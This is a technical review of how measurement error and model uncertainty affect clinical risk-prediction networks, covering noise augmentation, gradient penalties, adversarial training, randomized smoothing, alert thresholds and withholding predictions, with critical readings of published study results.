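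They trained each model 100 times on simulated patients, either drawing new patients each time or keeping the same patients and changing the random seed. The table gives the average interval width, in percentage points, for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

| Model | 500 patients, new each time | 500 patients, new seed only | 5,000 patients, new each time | 5,000 patients, new seed only |
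|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random-order training | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

In Miller and Blume's larger network, changing only the seed gave an interval less than a third as wide as new training data did with 500 patients, and about 60% as wide with 5,000. The difference in recommendations was even larger, with a flip rate at 500 patients of 40% when the patients changed and 6% when only the seed did. Miller and Blume nevertheless describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new training data.

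Changing only the seed can therefore greatly underestimate epistemic uncertainty. In the first row, the clearest case, deterministic training gives the same logistic regression every time, but another sample of 500 patients could have moved the predicted risk by 26 points. A developer with only one dataset can imitate new samples by training on random subsets of it.

Seed variation can also come from inexact training. In the second row, it rose from 8.3 to 10.5 points with ten times as many patients, so adding patients evidently would not reduce it. A logistic regression of this kind has a single best solution, so the variation must come from a training procedure that doesn't reach that solution exactly, and better training would reduce it.

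Wide intervals do not always change decisions. Miller and Blume also used data from a trial in which 7% of heart attack patients died within 30 days. The networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but the decision threshold was about 7%, so most of their predicted risks stayed above it. Networks that make similar predictions on ordinary data can still differ on other data, as the kidney injury networks from 2020 did when researchers shifted the time of day.

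### Three hard cases

Noise in a blood test is called aleatoric because more training data of the same kind can't reduce the uncertainty it causes, but testing a second sample from the patient would reduce it. The average of two independent readings has half the noise variance of one. If most of the noise comes from fluctuation in the patient, the second sample has to be taken at another time.

A test that nobody ordered has a similar effect. If a patient has no lactate result, the model has to average over all the values lactate might have had, which adds aleatoric uncertainty that ordering the test would partly remove. The missing result may also add epistemic uncertainty if almost every similar patient in the training data had one, because the network then had little chance to learn what a missing result means. Qiu and colleagues deleted values at random, so their results can't show how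 large this effect is when doctors decide whom to monitor partly by how ill a patient seems.

Uncertainty about a rare disease is epistemic when the inputs contain signs of the disease but the training data include only a few patients who have it. Many different risks are then plausible, and more patients would narrow the range. Similarly, Dusenberry and colleagues found that uncertainty was generally higher for rare words in clinical notes than for common ones. If the inputs contain no sign of the disease, the network cannot distinguish its patients from everyone else, however many are added. The uncertainty is then aleatoric until someone adds an informative test to the inputs.

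### Can the two parts be separated?

One objection to the whole distinction, which these cases support, is that the boundary moves whenever the developer changes the inputs. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* accepts this and defines aleatoric uncertainty relative to a given set of inputs. That definition is enough in practice, provided the developer states which inputs the model uses and which measurements staff could repeat or add.

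Another objection is that the result depends on the order of the calculation. In the worked example, we compared the networks within each draw and then averaged. If we instead average each network's risks over the draws first, both averages are 20%, so the choice of network contributes nothing and input noise contributes the full 0.0068. The two orders differ by 0.0004 only because the same input error changes network A's risk more than network B's. That 0.0004 comes from both sources together, and a developer can report it separately. In this example, input noise contributes far more than the choice of network in either order.

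Errors in one estimate can also affect the other, which is harder to fix. A network estimates aleatoric uncertainty from what it has learned, so the estimate is unreliable where it has learned little. In Qiu and colleagues' study, the half of the test patients with higher aleatoric estimates included about 281 deaths, and the other half about 93. They suggest that the network had learned less about patients who died because there were fewer of them. This explanation is epistemic, although the estimate is supposed to be aleatoric. In evidential learning, the formulas for both parts contain β/(α − 1), so an error in this quantity distorts both.

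Tan and colleagues' noise test partly answers this objection, because the two evidential estimates responded differently. For input noise, a stronger answer is that a laboratory can measure it without the network. We have no such independent check on the rest of the aleatoric uncertainty, so we should trust estimates of it less.

### What to do about each kind

If a patient's predicted risk varies mainly between noise draws and the range includes the decision threshold, staff should measure again. Leaving out the noise in one input at a time, as in a perturbation test, shows which measurement to repeat. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that extra measurements help most when the uncertainty is high and the predicted risk is in the middle of the range. They deleted half the data for all patients, then restored it for one sixteenth of them at a time. Restoring the data raised the overall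 AUROC by about 0.5% for the groups with the largest effect and by 0.04% for the group with the lowest uncertainty and risk.

If the networks disagree, the developer should find out whether changing the training patients or changing the seed causes most of the variation. If the patients are the main cause, the remedy is more data from people like those affected, but averaging several networks may be enough if it is the seed. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues averaged ten networks for emergency admissions, which raised τ from 0.93 to 0.98 and left the AUROC at 0.911. Averaging makes predictions steadier but can't supply information missing from the training data.

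Withholding the prediction makes sense when the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* distinguishes this case from an inconclusive prediction, which may still be statistically sound and useful to a doctor. Staff should first check the record, since a misfiled result or a wrong unit can make an ordinary patient look unfamiliar. With the cutoff used in that study, a hospital would withhold predictions for three in ten ordinary patients, but a cutoff that flagged fewer patients would miss more of the altered records.

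## Training a model that reacts less to input error

If a perturbation test shows that too many recommendations change, the developer can retrain the network to react less to input error. The methods range in complexity from adding noise to the training data, which takes a few lines of code, to redesigning the network. Most of them make the output change less when the inputs change, so they can also weaken the network's response to real illness.

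### Training on noisy copies

Noise augmentation needs only an estimate of the input error:

1. Write down the error in each input, including which errors occur together.
2. Each time training uses a patient's record, add a fresh random error to the raw values and recompute everything derived from them.
3. Keep the patient's outcome unchanged and train as usual.

Adding noise to the inputs during training makes it harder for the network to fit individual patients. The two patients in the earlier example differ by only 0.1 standard units in one input but have different outcomes. If the added noise has an SD of 0.25, their noisy copies mostly overlap, and the network fits the training data best by giving both patients similar risks.

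Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the noise does to the training loss. Suppose a network has one input x and output f(x), the outcome is t, and the noise ε has an average of zero and a variance of σ². For small noise,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε f′(x) + ½ ε² f″(x)

We put this into the squared error, (f(x + ε) − t)², and average over the noise. Terms with a single ε average to zero and ε² averages to σ², which leaves

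(f(x) − t)² + σ² f′(x)² + σ² (f(x) − t) f″(x)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The last term disappears near the best fit, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average outcome, so f(x) − t averages to about zero among patients with the same x. The result is

loss with noise ≈ ordinary loss + noise variance × squared gradient

Doubling the noise SD therefore makes the penalty on steep slopes four times as strong.

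Bishop assumed independent noise of equal size in every input. Without that assumption, the same derivation gives a penalty of gᵀΣg, which is the square of the SD in the first-order rule. Training with realistic noise therefore penalises the variance that measurement error causes in the output.

Risk models usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For this loss, Bishop's result can be written as a penalty of ½ × p(1 − p) × the variance that input noise causes in the logit, where p is the predicted risk. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a risk of 50%, 0.15 at 18% and 0.02 at 2%. If a hospital acts at a risk of 2%, noise augmentation therefore does little to make the logit less sensitive to input error near that threshold.

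Correlation between input errors changes what the network learns. In the earlier model that uses the change in creatinine between two days, the slopes are 5 and −5 logits per mg/dL. Independent errors with an SD of 0.05 mg/dL give a penalty of 0.125, while a random shift that affects both readings equally gives a penalty of 0. The penalty therefore discourages use of the change in creatinine when the errors are independent and favors it when the error is shared. A developer who assumes the wrong correlation may train the network to rely on this change too much or too little.

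The derivation assumes small errors, so it doesn't cover a large one such as a missing diagnosis code. Augmentation still works for large errors. The program can delete codes from the copies, or put values in the wrong units, at the rates an audit found.

With larger noise, the network learns a blurred version of the true relation, as Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) show in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. If the true risk jumped at a potassium of 6.0 mmol/L and the added noise had an SD of 0.36 mmol/L, the network would learn a gradual rise between about 5.3 and 6.7 mmol/L. Reed and colleagues also point out that training needs many more passes through the data to average out the noise.

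Another problem is that the training data already contain measurement error. If the true values have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.25, ordinary training turns a true slope of 1 into 0.8, which is right for readings with that much error. Adding a second error of the same size to each training reading lowers the slope to 1/1.5 = 0.67. New patients' readings contain only one error, so the predictions will be too close to the average, with a calibration slope of about 1.2.

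The developer can correct this by recalibrating the model on unaltered data. In a linear model with one input, however, recalibration restores the original slope and cancels the effect of augmentation. Augmentation helps only if it removes sharp changes in predicted risk between similar patients or shifts weight from noisy inputs to more reliable ones.

### Results with noisy training data

Campagner and colleagues tested augmentation on the COVID-19 blood tests on which their ordinary models had performed poorly. They made 100 noisy copies of each training patient's results and trained a support vector machine (SVM) and a boosted-tree model on them. They also tried methods that represent each patient as a distribution of possible values.

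| Model | Average fall in AUROC on noisy test values |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.12 |
| SVM trained on noisy copies | 0.003 |
| Forest trained on distributions | 0.003 |
| SVM trained on distributions | 0.08 |

The augmented boosted trees and the forest did best on the noisy values, with an AUROC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 79%. The SVM for distributions was the only new model whose performance fell significantly.

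The 100 copies make some models much slower to train. According to Campagner and colleagues' formulas, training time for the SVM grows with the square of the number of cases, so it takes about 10,000 times as long. Boosted trees take about 170 times as long. The forest avoids this slowdown by drawing a new version of each patient for every tree. A neural network can similarly draw new noise in every pass through the data, without storing any copies.

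The same simulator produced the noise for training and testing, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer misjudges the error. If the real noise had twice the assumed standard deviation, the penalty on steep slopes would be a quarter of what it should be.

The simulator also added much more noise to the neutrophil percentages of uninfected patients than to those of infected ones. A model trained on the copies can learn to treat extreme percentages as a sign of no infection, which would improve its test results. The pseudo-code for the distribution methods uses a test patient's true diagnosis to set the width of that patient's distribution. A hospital would not know the diagnosis, so some of the apparent robustness may come from the simulation.

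Campagner and colleagues did not test deep networks, and one often-repeated result for deep networks is weaker evidence for adding noise to training data than it seems. In their review *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram*, Xiong, Lee and Chan (2022) recommend adding noise because a 2019 study got 1% higher accuracy from ECG heartbeats with noise than from heartbeats without it. But they also attribute the difference to the filter, which removed useful information along with the noise. The study therefore seems to have compared unfiltered heartbeats with filtered ones, without adding any noise. Two other studies in the review did better with filtered signals. In one, accuracy was 95.2% with filtering and 93.5% without.

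### Penalising the slope directly

Bishop's derivation suggests adding the squared gradient to the loss and leaving the data unchanged. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop recommends penalties over training with noise for most practical applications. Unlike training with noise, a gradient penalty doesn't depend on randomly drawn errors. Each training step typically takes two or three times as long, though, because the program has to calculate how the gradient depends on the weights. The penalty also misses the effects of large errors, because it measures the gradient only at the recorded values.

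Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, applied such a penalty to networks that classify ECGs. The loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ √(Σ (∂zₖ/∂x_d)²)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, x_d is one sample of the signal, and the sum runs over all classes, all samples and all ECGs in a training batch. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. When clinical inputs have different amounts of noise, it would make sense to multiply each squared slope by that input's noise variance.

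Ma and Liang extended every recording in one dataset to 33,792 samples, and at that length the original loss produced infinite or undefined values. To fix this, they divided the penalty by the number of ECGs and classes, and did not switch it on until the 11th pass through the data. *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (2020) describes a similar solution that averages the squared slopes instead of summing them.

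A network can reduce this penalty by making all its logits smaller, which does nothing for its classifications. If noise moves a logit of 2 by 0.4, halving everything gives a logit of 1 that moves by 0.2, and the sign of the logit is as easy to reverse as before. Ma and Liang therefore propose a penalty that divides the slope by the logit:

R = ε × Σ|slopes of the correct class's logit| / |that logit|

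For small errors, R is the largest relative change in the logit that can result from changing each ECG sample by up to ε. Halving the logit and its slopes leaves R unchanged. Training adds β log(R + 1) to the loss only for ECGs that the network already classifies correctly.

Ma and Liang chose β using the geometric mean of accuracy on clean ECGs and average accuracy over a range of attack strengths. They report much better resistance to adversarial attacks with minimal change in accuracy on clean ECGs. Because their tests used deliberate attacks, we can't infer from them how much the penalty would lower the re-measurement flip rate. A hospital could calculate the same score with its measured noise levels in place of the attacks.

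**Spectral normalisation** limits the slope everywhere, including far from the training patients. During training, the program repeatedly estimates the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, then divides the layer's weights by that factor so that the layer can't enlarge the change. If the functions between the layers don't enlarge changes either, a multiplier on the final logit sets the Lipschitz bound for the whole network. The method adds little computation.

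Scaling down a layer's weights also shrinks its useful responses. Suppose a layer triples input changes in one direction and halves them in another. Dividing its weights by 3 leaves factors of 1 and 0.17. If noise mostly arrives in the first direction and signs of illness in the second, the layer responds less to both and is no better at telling them apart. The resulting bound on the whole network's response is also loose, so a network with many such layers may respond much less to input changes than intended.

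There is little clinical evidence that spectral normalisation makes models less sensitive to measurement error. The distance-aware networks for intensive care also constrain their layers, but they were tested on whether they flagged altered records, not on how often their recommendations changed.

### Training against the worst error

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most damaging error the program can find:

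1. Calculate how the loss for a patient changes with each input.
2. Move every input a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If an input has moved further than a limit ε, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat these steps, for example ten times.
5. Train on the average of the losses for the original and altered records.

Training takes roughly ten times as long with ten repetitions. Ma and Liang also found that their networks had trouble converging on the long recordings, so they started adversarial training in the 11th pass and raised ε gradually after that.

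*Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical imaging study in which an attack lowered a network's accuracy from 90.1% to 27.4%, and adversarial training raised it to 96.6%. The last figure is oddly higher than the original accuracy on unaltered images. The attack takes a single step along the gradient, so the retrained network may have learned to recognise the pattern this leaves in the image, which would not help it with a badly taken scan.

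Robustness to attacks can also conflict with robustness to ordinary noise. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) combines adversarial training with randomly altered images. In a later study, networks trained this way stayed robust to common noise and kept their accuracy on clean images, but became less accurate under attack.

When a model has many inputs, the worst-case error does not represent ordinary measurement noise well. With 51 inputs, the worst-case error can move the logit about seven times as much as random noise does, so training against it may reduce the network's sensitivity to its inputs far more than ordinary measurement error requires.

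A high limit can also make the network ignore signs of disease. *Improve robustness of DNN for ECG signal classification* (2020) includes networks trained with limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the signal's highest value is scaled to 1, as in Ma and Liang's data, and the tallest spike is 1 mV, a limit of 0.1 lets each sample change by up to 0.1 mV. Many P waves are about that tall, so the network could learn to ignore them.

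### Noise inside the network

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, add noise to a network's internal values instead of its inputs. They first train an ordinary network and run it on clean and altered versions of the same images. At one layer, they calculate the covariance matrix of the differences in internal values between the two versions, which describes how those values change together when an image is altered. They then freeze the weights up to that layer and retrain the later ones on clean images, while adding Gaussian noise with this covariance at the layer.

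They tested the method mainly on small pictures of clothing, so the results are not clinical evidence. But the effect of the noise's structure was large:

| Noise added inside the network | Accuracy with strong motion blur |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Independent, equal in every internal value | 29% |
| With the covariance caused by motion blur | 64% |

Independent noise gave no protection, which is a reason to model errors that occur together, such as those from haemolysis. Preble and colleagues also found that noise modelled on one natural disturbance mostly gave little or no protection against others. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images.

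Even when models are trained without simulated noise, their robustness depends on the type of error. In a *TRACE* comparison of ECG networks trained this way, the study's own network no longer performed best under slow signal drift. On one large dataset, its F1 was 52%, while two networks trained with self-supervised objectives, which don't rely on diagnostic labels, stayed above 56%.

### Giving less weight to unreliable data

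Another approach is to let the network rely less on whichever source of data seems unreliable. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities*, built such a method for intensive care models that combine several kinds of data. For each kind, the network produces a mean, which summarises the content, and an SD σ, which is meant to express its noise. The weight of each source is proportional to

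e^(ϑ/σ)

where ϑ is a setting that controls how strongly the weights differ. With ϑ = 1, a source with σ = 0.5 gets 73% of the weight and a source with σ = 1 gets 27%. A missing source starts with a high σ, so the network needs no invented values to fill the gap.

Training lasts 100 passes through the data. The layers that estimate σ stay fixed for the first 20 passes, so that the network first learns to summarise the content. The loss contains a term that pulls the estimated distributions towards a standard Gaussian to prevent overfitting.

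Gong and colleagues added the method to an existing network, MUSE, and tested both versions on MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, and on eICU. They added Gaussian noise whose SD was 0.1 or 0.3 times the signal's. The table shows the AUROC for predicting death in MIMIC-IV.

| Noise | MUSE | MUSE with uncertainty weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.923 | 0.0226 |
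| 0.1 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.0240 |
| 0.3 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.0233 |

Gong and colleagues write that the gap widens further under high noise and take this as evidence of stronger robustness, but their figures show a slightly smaller gap at a noise level of 0.3 than at 0.1. The gap is also smaller at 0.3 for deaths in eICU and for readmissions in both databases. The new version predicts better throughout, but both versions lose about 0.10 in AUROC from no noise to high noise, so the new one is hardly more robust.

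Most of the improvement may not come from estimating the noise in each source. Removing that part lowered the AUROC without added noise only from 0.923 to 0.919, still above the original network's 0.900.

The design of the test may explain why the weights didn't help more. If noise affects every source to a similar extent, shifting weight from one to another gains little. The network also has to estimate σ from the data it receives, so it may detect a noisy waveform but not an ordinary error in a blood test.

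The method seems better suited to missing data. When the researchers removed half of the sources at random, the AUROC was still about 0.85. When the chance that a source was missing depended on the patient's data, which is closer to hospital practice, performance held up only until about 30% were missing.

The tests also show that small input errors can change such networks' scores considerably. The noise in the inputs had only a tenth of the signal's spread. If MUSE's scores are Gaussian with equal spread among survivors and patients who died, the fall from 0.900 to 0.869 means that this noise moved the scores by about half their spread within each group. Gong and colleagues do not state whether the training data were also noisy, so we can't tell how much ordinary augmentation would have helped.

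### What a flatter model can miss

Training with added noise reduces a model's response to an input most when the noise is large compared with the input's normal spread, and such inputs often contain early signs of illness. On the ward described earlier, creatinine levels have an SD of 0.5 mg/dL and noise of 0.05, while 12-hour changes have an SD of 0.1 and noise of 0.07. If each were the only input to a linear model, training with this noise added would reduce the slope for the level by 1% and the slope for the change by a third. A real rise of 0.3 mg/dL in 12 hours would then add a third less to the prediction.

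The developer should therefore compare the network's response before and after retraining, using patients who deteriorated. Suppose a deterioration originally adds 0.95 to the logit, and noise gives the logit an SD of 0.10. If retraining changes these figures to 0.70 and 0.05, the response is smaller but rises from 9.5 to 14 times the noise SD, and recalibration may restore the right risks. If the figures become 0.40 and 0.05, the response falls to 8 times the noise SD, because the network has lost more of its response to illness than to noise. A low flip rate alone is not enough, because a network can also fail to respond to dangerous vital signs, as the intensive care models did.

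Training with one noise level for everyone also protects some patients less than others from measurement error. Potassium is noisier in haemodialysis patients (an SD of 0.36 mmol/L) than in healthy people (0.23), so training with the healthy figure penalises potassium's slope only about 40% as strongly as training with the dialysis figure. Using the higher figure for everyone would make the network respond too weakly to real changes in people with less noisy readings.

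Adding random noise centred on zero to the training data can't correct an error whose average differs between groups, such as the skin-tone error of pulse oximeters. The remedy is a better device or a correction based on arterial blood samples. In a study of 1,084 participants by Muhammad and colleagues, altering the data used to diagnose Parkinson's disease widened the differences in model performance between demographic groups. This evidence is indirect because the models were decision trees and random forests, and the alterations simulated attacks rather than measurement error.

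A developer who has separate noise estimates for each group can use them in augmentation, then check the flip rate and the true positive rate in every group. The added noise should depend on the outcome only if the error in real measurements does. Otherwise, the network may learn to recognise the outcome from the noise.

The choice of method depends mainly on the error. Errors-in-variables training, included in the table, is useful when the noise during use will differ from the noise in the training data.

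| Method | Error it suits | Extra effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | Measurement noise of known size, or record errors at audited rates | Small, if the network draws new noise in each pass | Flattens real effects, and depends on the right correlations |
| Gradient penalty | Small random errors in continuous inputs | Training two or three times as slow | Ignores large errors and yes-or-no inputs |
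| Spectral normalisation | Errors of unknown direction, where the developer needs a limit for every patient | Small | Weakens responses to illness as well as noise |
| Errors-in-variables training | Noise that will change between training and use | Several draws per patient, and a noise estimate for both settings | Too extreme if staff enter noisy readings directly |
| Noise inside the network | One known disturbance that changes many inputs together | Partial retraining with examples of the disturbance | Little protection against other disturbances, and no clinical test |
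| Adversarial training | Deliberate attacks | Training about ten times as slow | Can flatten the network far more than ordinary noise requires |
| Uncertainty-weighted fusion | A missing or visibly poor source of data | A new network design | Can't detect a wrong value that looks normal |

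## Using and monitoring a model on noisy input

Even a carefully trained network will receive wrong values once a hospital uses it. Staff can catch some of these errors before the model runs and repeat doubtful measurements. The hospital can also choose how the system turns a predicted risk into an alert and when to withhold a prediction.

### Checking the input

The simplest check is to set plausible limits for each input, but deleting every value outside them can remove the results that matter most. Suppose a program treats any potassium above 8.0 mmol/L as an error and replaces it with an average of 4.3. The model would then receive a normal value for a patient with kidney failure whose true potassium is a dangerous 8.4, and could predict too low a risk.

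The program should check each input against two sets of limits. The first should block values that no living patient could have, such as a temperature of 370 °C. The second should flag values that are extreme but possible, so that the program keeps them and asks staff to confirm them. Meanwhile, the program can run the model once with the value and once with it missing, to see whether the recommendation depends on it.

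The same rules for processing inputs have to apply in training and in use. The developers of one ovarian cancer model capped the diameter of the tumour's largest solid part at 50 mm. In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of omitting the cap when using the model. In data from 5,914 women, the AUROC fell by less than 0.01, but the logit was on average 0.44 too high, enough to turn a risk of 14% into a predicted 20%.

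Range checks catch a glucose value in the wrong unit because the number is off by a factor of 18, but they mostly miss smaller errors. For example, laboratories report D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, in two units that differ about twofold, as Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues point out in *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine*. Converting between them reliably requires knowing both the unit and the assay. The program should therefore compare each result's stored unit with the one used in training. Because stored units can be wrong, it should also compare each hospital's median with the training median, which would reveal a twofold shift even if each value looked normal on its own.

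When several readings arrive close together, the median protects against one bad entry. For heart rates of 82, 84 and 8, the median is 82 and the mean is 58. COMPOSER, a deep network that predicts sepsis, takes the median of each hour's readings. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), who describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, also make old readings count for less. The network multiplies each standardised value by

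2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α² × hours/24)))

and learns a separate α for each variable. With α = 1, a new reading counts fully, a day-old one counts 54% and a two-day-old one 24%. The value fades towards the training average, so an old error gradually loses its influence, but so does an old reading that was correct.

Quality checks for sensor signals can reject abnormal heartbeats along with noise, so the hospital should compare how often the checks discard data from patients with and without the outcome.

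### Measuring again

In the earlier example, the patient's true values give a risk of 18% and the alert threshold is 20%. Averaging two independent readings divides the noise SD by √2. This lowers the chance of a false alert from 26% to 18% in the shallow model, but only from 43% to 40% in the steep one. Getting the steep model down to 18% would take 28 readings. A second reading helps the steep model more when the patient's true risk is further from the threshold. At a true risk of 10%, it lowers the chance of a false alert from 14% to 6%.

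Staff should average two readings rather than wait for two alerts in a row. For a patient with a true risk of 22%, the shallow model correctly raises an alert 73% of the time from one reading and 80% from the average of two. Requiring both readings to trigger an alert would lower the rate to 53%.

How much a repeat helps also depends on when staff take it. With an analytical CV of 2.5% and a biological CV of 4.5%, a single creatinine result has a total CV of 5.1%. Averaging two analyses of the same tube lowers this only to 4.8%, while averaging samples from two different days lowers it to 3.6%. But if creatinine is rising, the average of an old and a new sample shows only half the rise. A prompt repeat is therefore safer for predicting kidney injury in the next 48 hours, even though it removes less noise.

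Averaged readings also contain less error than the single readings the developer trained the model on. If single readings have a reliability ratio of 0.8, the average of two has a ratio of 0.89. The predicted risks will then be slightly too close to the average risk, with a calibration slope of about 1.1.

Taking a second reading does not remove systematic error and can make the wrong answer more consistent. If the input always reads 0.25 standard units too high, the shallow model wrongly raises an alert for the 18% patient 64% of the time from one reading and 69% of the time from two.

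### Averaging predictions over simulated noise

A developer can also make the prediction more stable without changing the measurement. The program makes many noisy copies of the patient's inputs, runs the network on each and averages the predicted risks.

Averaging predictions over measurement noise helps most where the network's predicted risk jumps sharply. Suppose the predicted risk is 10% below a potassium of 6.0 mmol/L and 40% above it. Readings of 5.9 and 6.1 mmol/L then give risks 30 percentage points apart. Averaging over noise with an SD of 0.36 mmol/L changes these risks to 22% and 28%.

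Averaging the predictions adds no information about the patient, so it can't replace a second measurement. It also raises the steep model's predicted risk from 18% to 20.4%, as calculated earlier, which would trigger the alarm. The developer should therefore recalibrate the averaged predictions.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote across noisy copies of a patient's inputs. It repeatedly adds Gaussian noise with an SD of σ to all inputs, records whether the network recommends action each time, and returns the more common recommendation. For the steep model and the 18% patient, only 43% of copies would produce an alert, so the majority vote gives no alert even though the average risk is above the threshold.

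The attraction of the vote is a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no input error can change the winning recommendation if its total size is below

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the probability that the model predicts the winning class for a noisy copy of the input, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a Gaussian curve. When p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so noise of 0.25 standard units gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

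The proof covers every possible network with the same p by finding the one whose prediction an error could change most easily. That network is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the error. An error of size r lowers its winning probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below the radius. The guarantee therefore holds for any network, however sharply its output changes with its input.

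The program can only estimate p. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, p is at least about 0.88 with 99% confidence, and the radius shrinks to 0.29. Even if all 1,000 agree, the program can certify a radius of only about 0.65.

These radii are small compared with ordinary measurement error. In the shallow model, 74% of copies vote against an alert for the 18% patient, so the radius is 0.16, less than the noise SD of 0.25. The radius equals the patient's distance from the threshold because smoothing does not change a linear model's decisions, as Cohen and colleagues show. With this much noise in each of 51 inputs, a typical error has a total size of 1.8. Most such errors don't change the decision because they point in random directions, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. For ordinary noise, the re-measurement flip rate is more informative than the radius.

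A single radius also doesn't suit inputs in raw laboratory units, because an error of 0.32 is large for creatinine in mg/dL but negligible for a platelet count in the hundreds. One solution is to divide each input by its own noise SD before smoothing with σ = 1. At p = 0.9, the radius is then 1.28 noise SDs, which allows an error of 0.06 mg/dL if only creatinine is wrong (noise SD 0.05) or 0.46 mmol/L if only potassium is wrong (noise SD 0.36). *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions of the method that directly certify regions whose width differs between inputs.

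The certificate applies to the smoothed decision, which can still be wrong. A network that never recommends action would get the largest possible radius for every patient. Heavy smoothing also lowers accuracy. On a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of images correctly with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

### Showing a range and steadying the alerts

The screen could show the 18% along with the range in which a second measurement would probably put the risk. If the 18% comes from one reading, the range is about 11% to 28% for the shallow model and 3% to 64% for the steep one. A doctor who sees the steep model's range knows not to rely on the 18%. The range should be labeled as covering measurement error only, since it leaves out doubt about whether the model itself is right.

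A model that updates every hour can also switch its alert on and off when the patient's condition hasn't changed. If a patient's true risk is 20% and the error each hour is independent, the shallow model's alert changes about 12 times a day with a single threshold at 20%. If the alert starts at 24% and stops only when the predicted risk falls below 16%, it changes between two and three times a day. The steep model's alert would still change about nine times a day, so that model would require a wider gap between the two thresholds.

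The gap delays some correct alerts. For a patient with a true risk of 22%, the shallow model takes 3.5 hours on average to raise an alert with a threshold of 24%, compared with 1.4 hours with a threshold of 20%. Shashikumar and colleagues used a simpler rule, silencing their model for six hours after each alarm. This limits repeated alarms but also hides any deterioration during those hours.

### Withholding a prediction

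COMPOSER gives no risk for a patient who differs too much from its stored training examples. During development, Shashikumar and colleagues stored two sets of these examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each new case, the program measures how similar the model's internal representation of the patient is to each set, then calculates the share of examples in that set that are at least as unusual as the new case. If this share is 5% or less for both sets, the program labels the case "indeterminate".

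In tests on data from intensive care units and emergency departments in two US hospital systems, the sepsis model withheld about 20% of its hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. A median of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every prediction withheld during the hours when the model should have warned of it.

In the second system's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network. Withholding predictions can't explain all of this difference, because the two networks also process their inputs differently. The researchers don't report a comparison with a version of COMPOSER that has to make a prediction every time. Withholding a random quarter of the predictions would also have removed about a quarter of the false alarms.

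Shashikumar and colleagues report that 23.0% of the simpler network's alarms were correct, slightly below COMPOSER's 24.3%, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the others they report. Only about 3% of the hours counted as septic, and the simpler network raised 0.296 false alarms per hour, so at most about 9% of its alarms could have been correct, unless the researchers counted alarms differently for the two measures.

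COMPOSER was later used in two emergency departments in San Diego, where it alerted nurses. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared the 705 days before its introduction with the 145 days after. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital after the introduction, compared with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model of earlier trends. The death rate before the introduction was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no control group from the same period. The study supports using the whole system but can't show how much withholding predictions contributed.

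Models other than deep networks can also withhold predictions. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* applies a related method to boosted trees that predict death from sepsis. In either kind of model, withholding is suited to records with many gaps or unusual combinations of values, but it won't catch ordinary measurement error.

Staff may also mistake a missing prediction for a low risk. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what a doctor should do with an indeterminate case. They suggest separating cases with many missing values from cases with few, and say the system could recommend further tests for the first group. They also suggest tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases, because a change may mean the model needs updating.

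### When the analyser, device or hospital changes

Luijken and Groenwold's group simulated changes in measurement noise in 2019, then studied real measurements in 2020. In the 2020 study, they developed logistic regressions with one version of an input and tested them on the same patients with another version, so only the measurement changed.

| Version at development → version in use | Calibration slope | Change in AUROC |
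|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy hormone in blood → in urine | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Pregnancy hormone in urine → in blood | 1.67 | +0.08 |
| Pregnancy hormone in blood, one test kit → another | 1.01 | +0.01 |
| Tumour blood flow scored 1 to 4 → only 1 or 4 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
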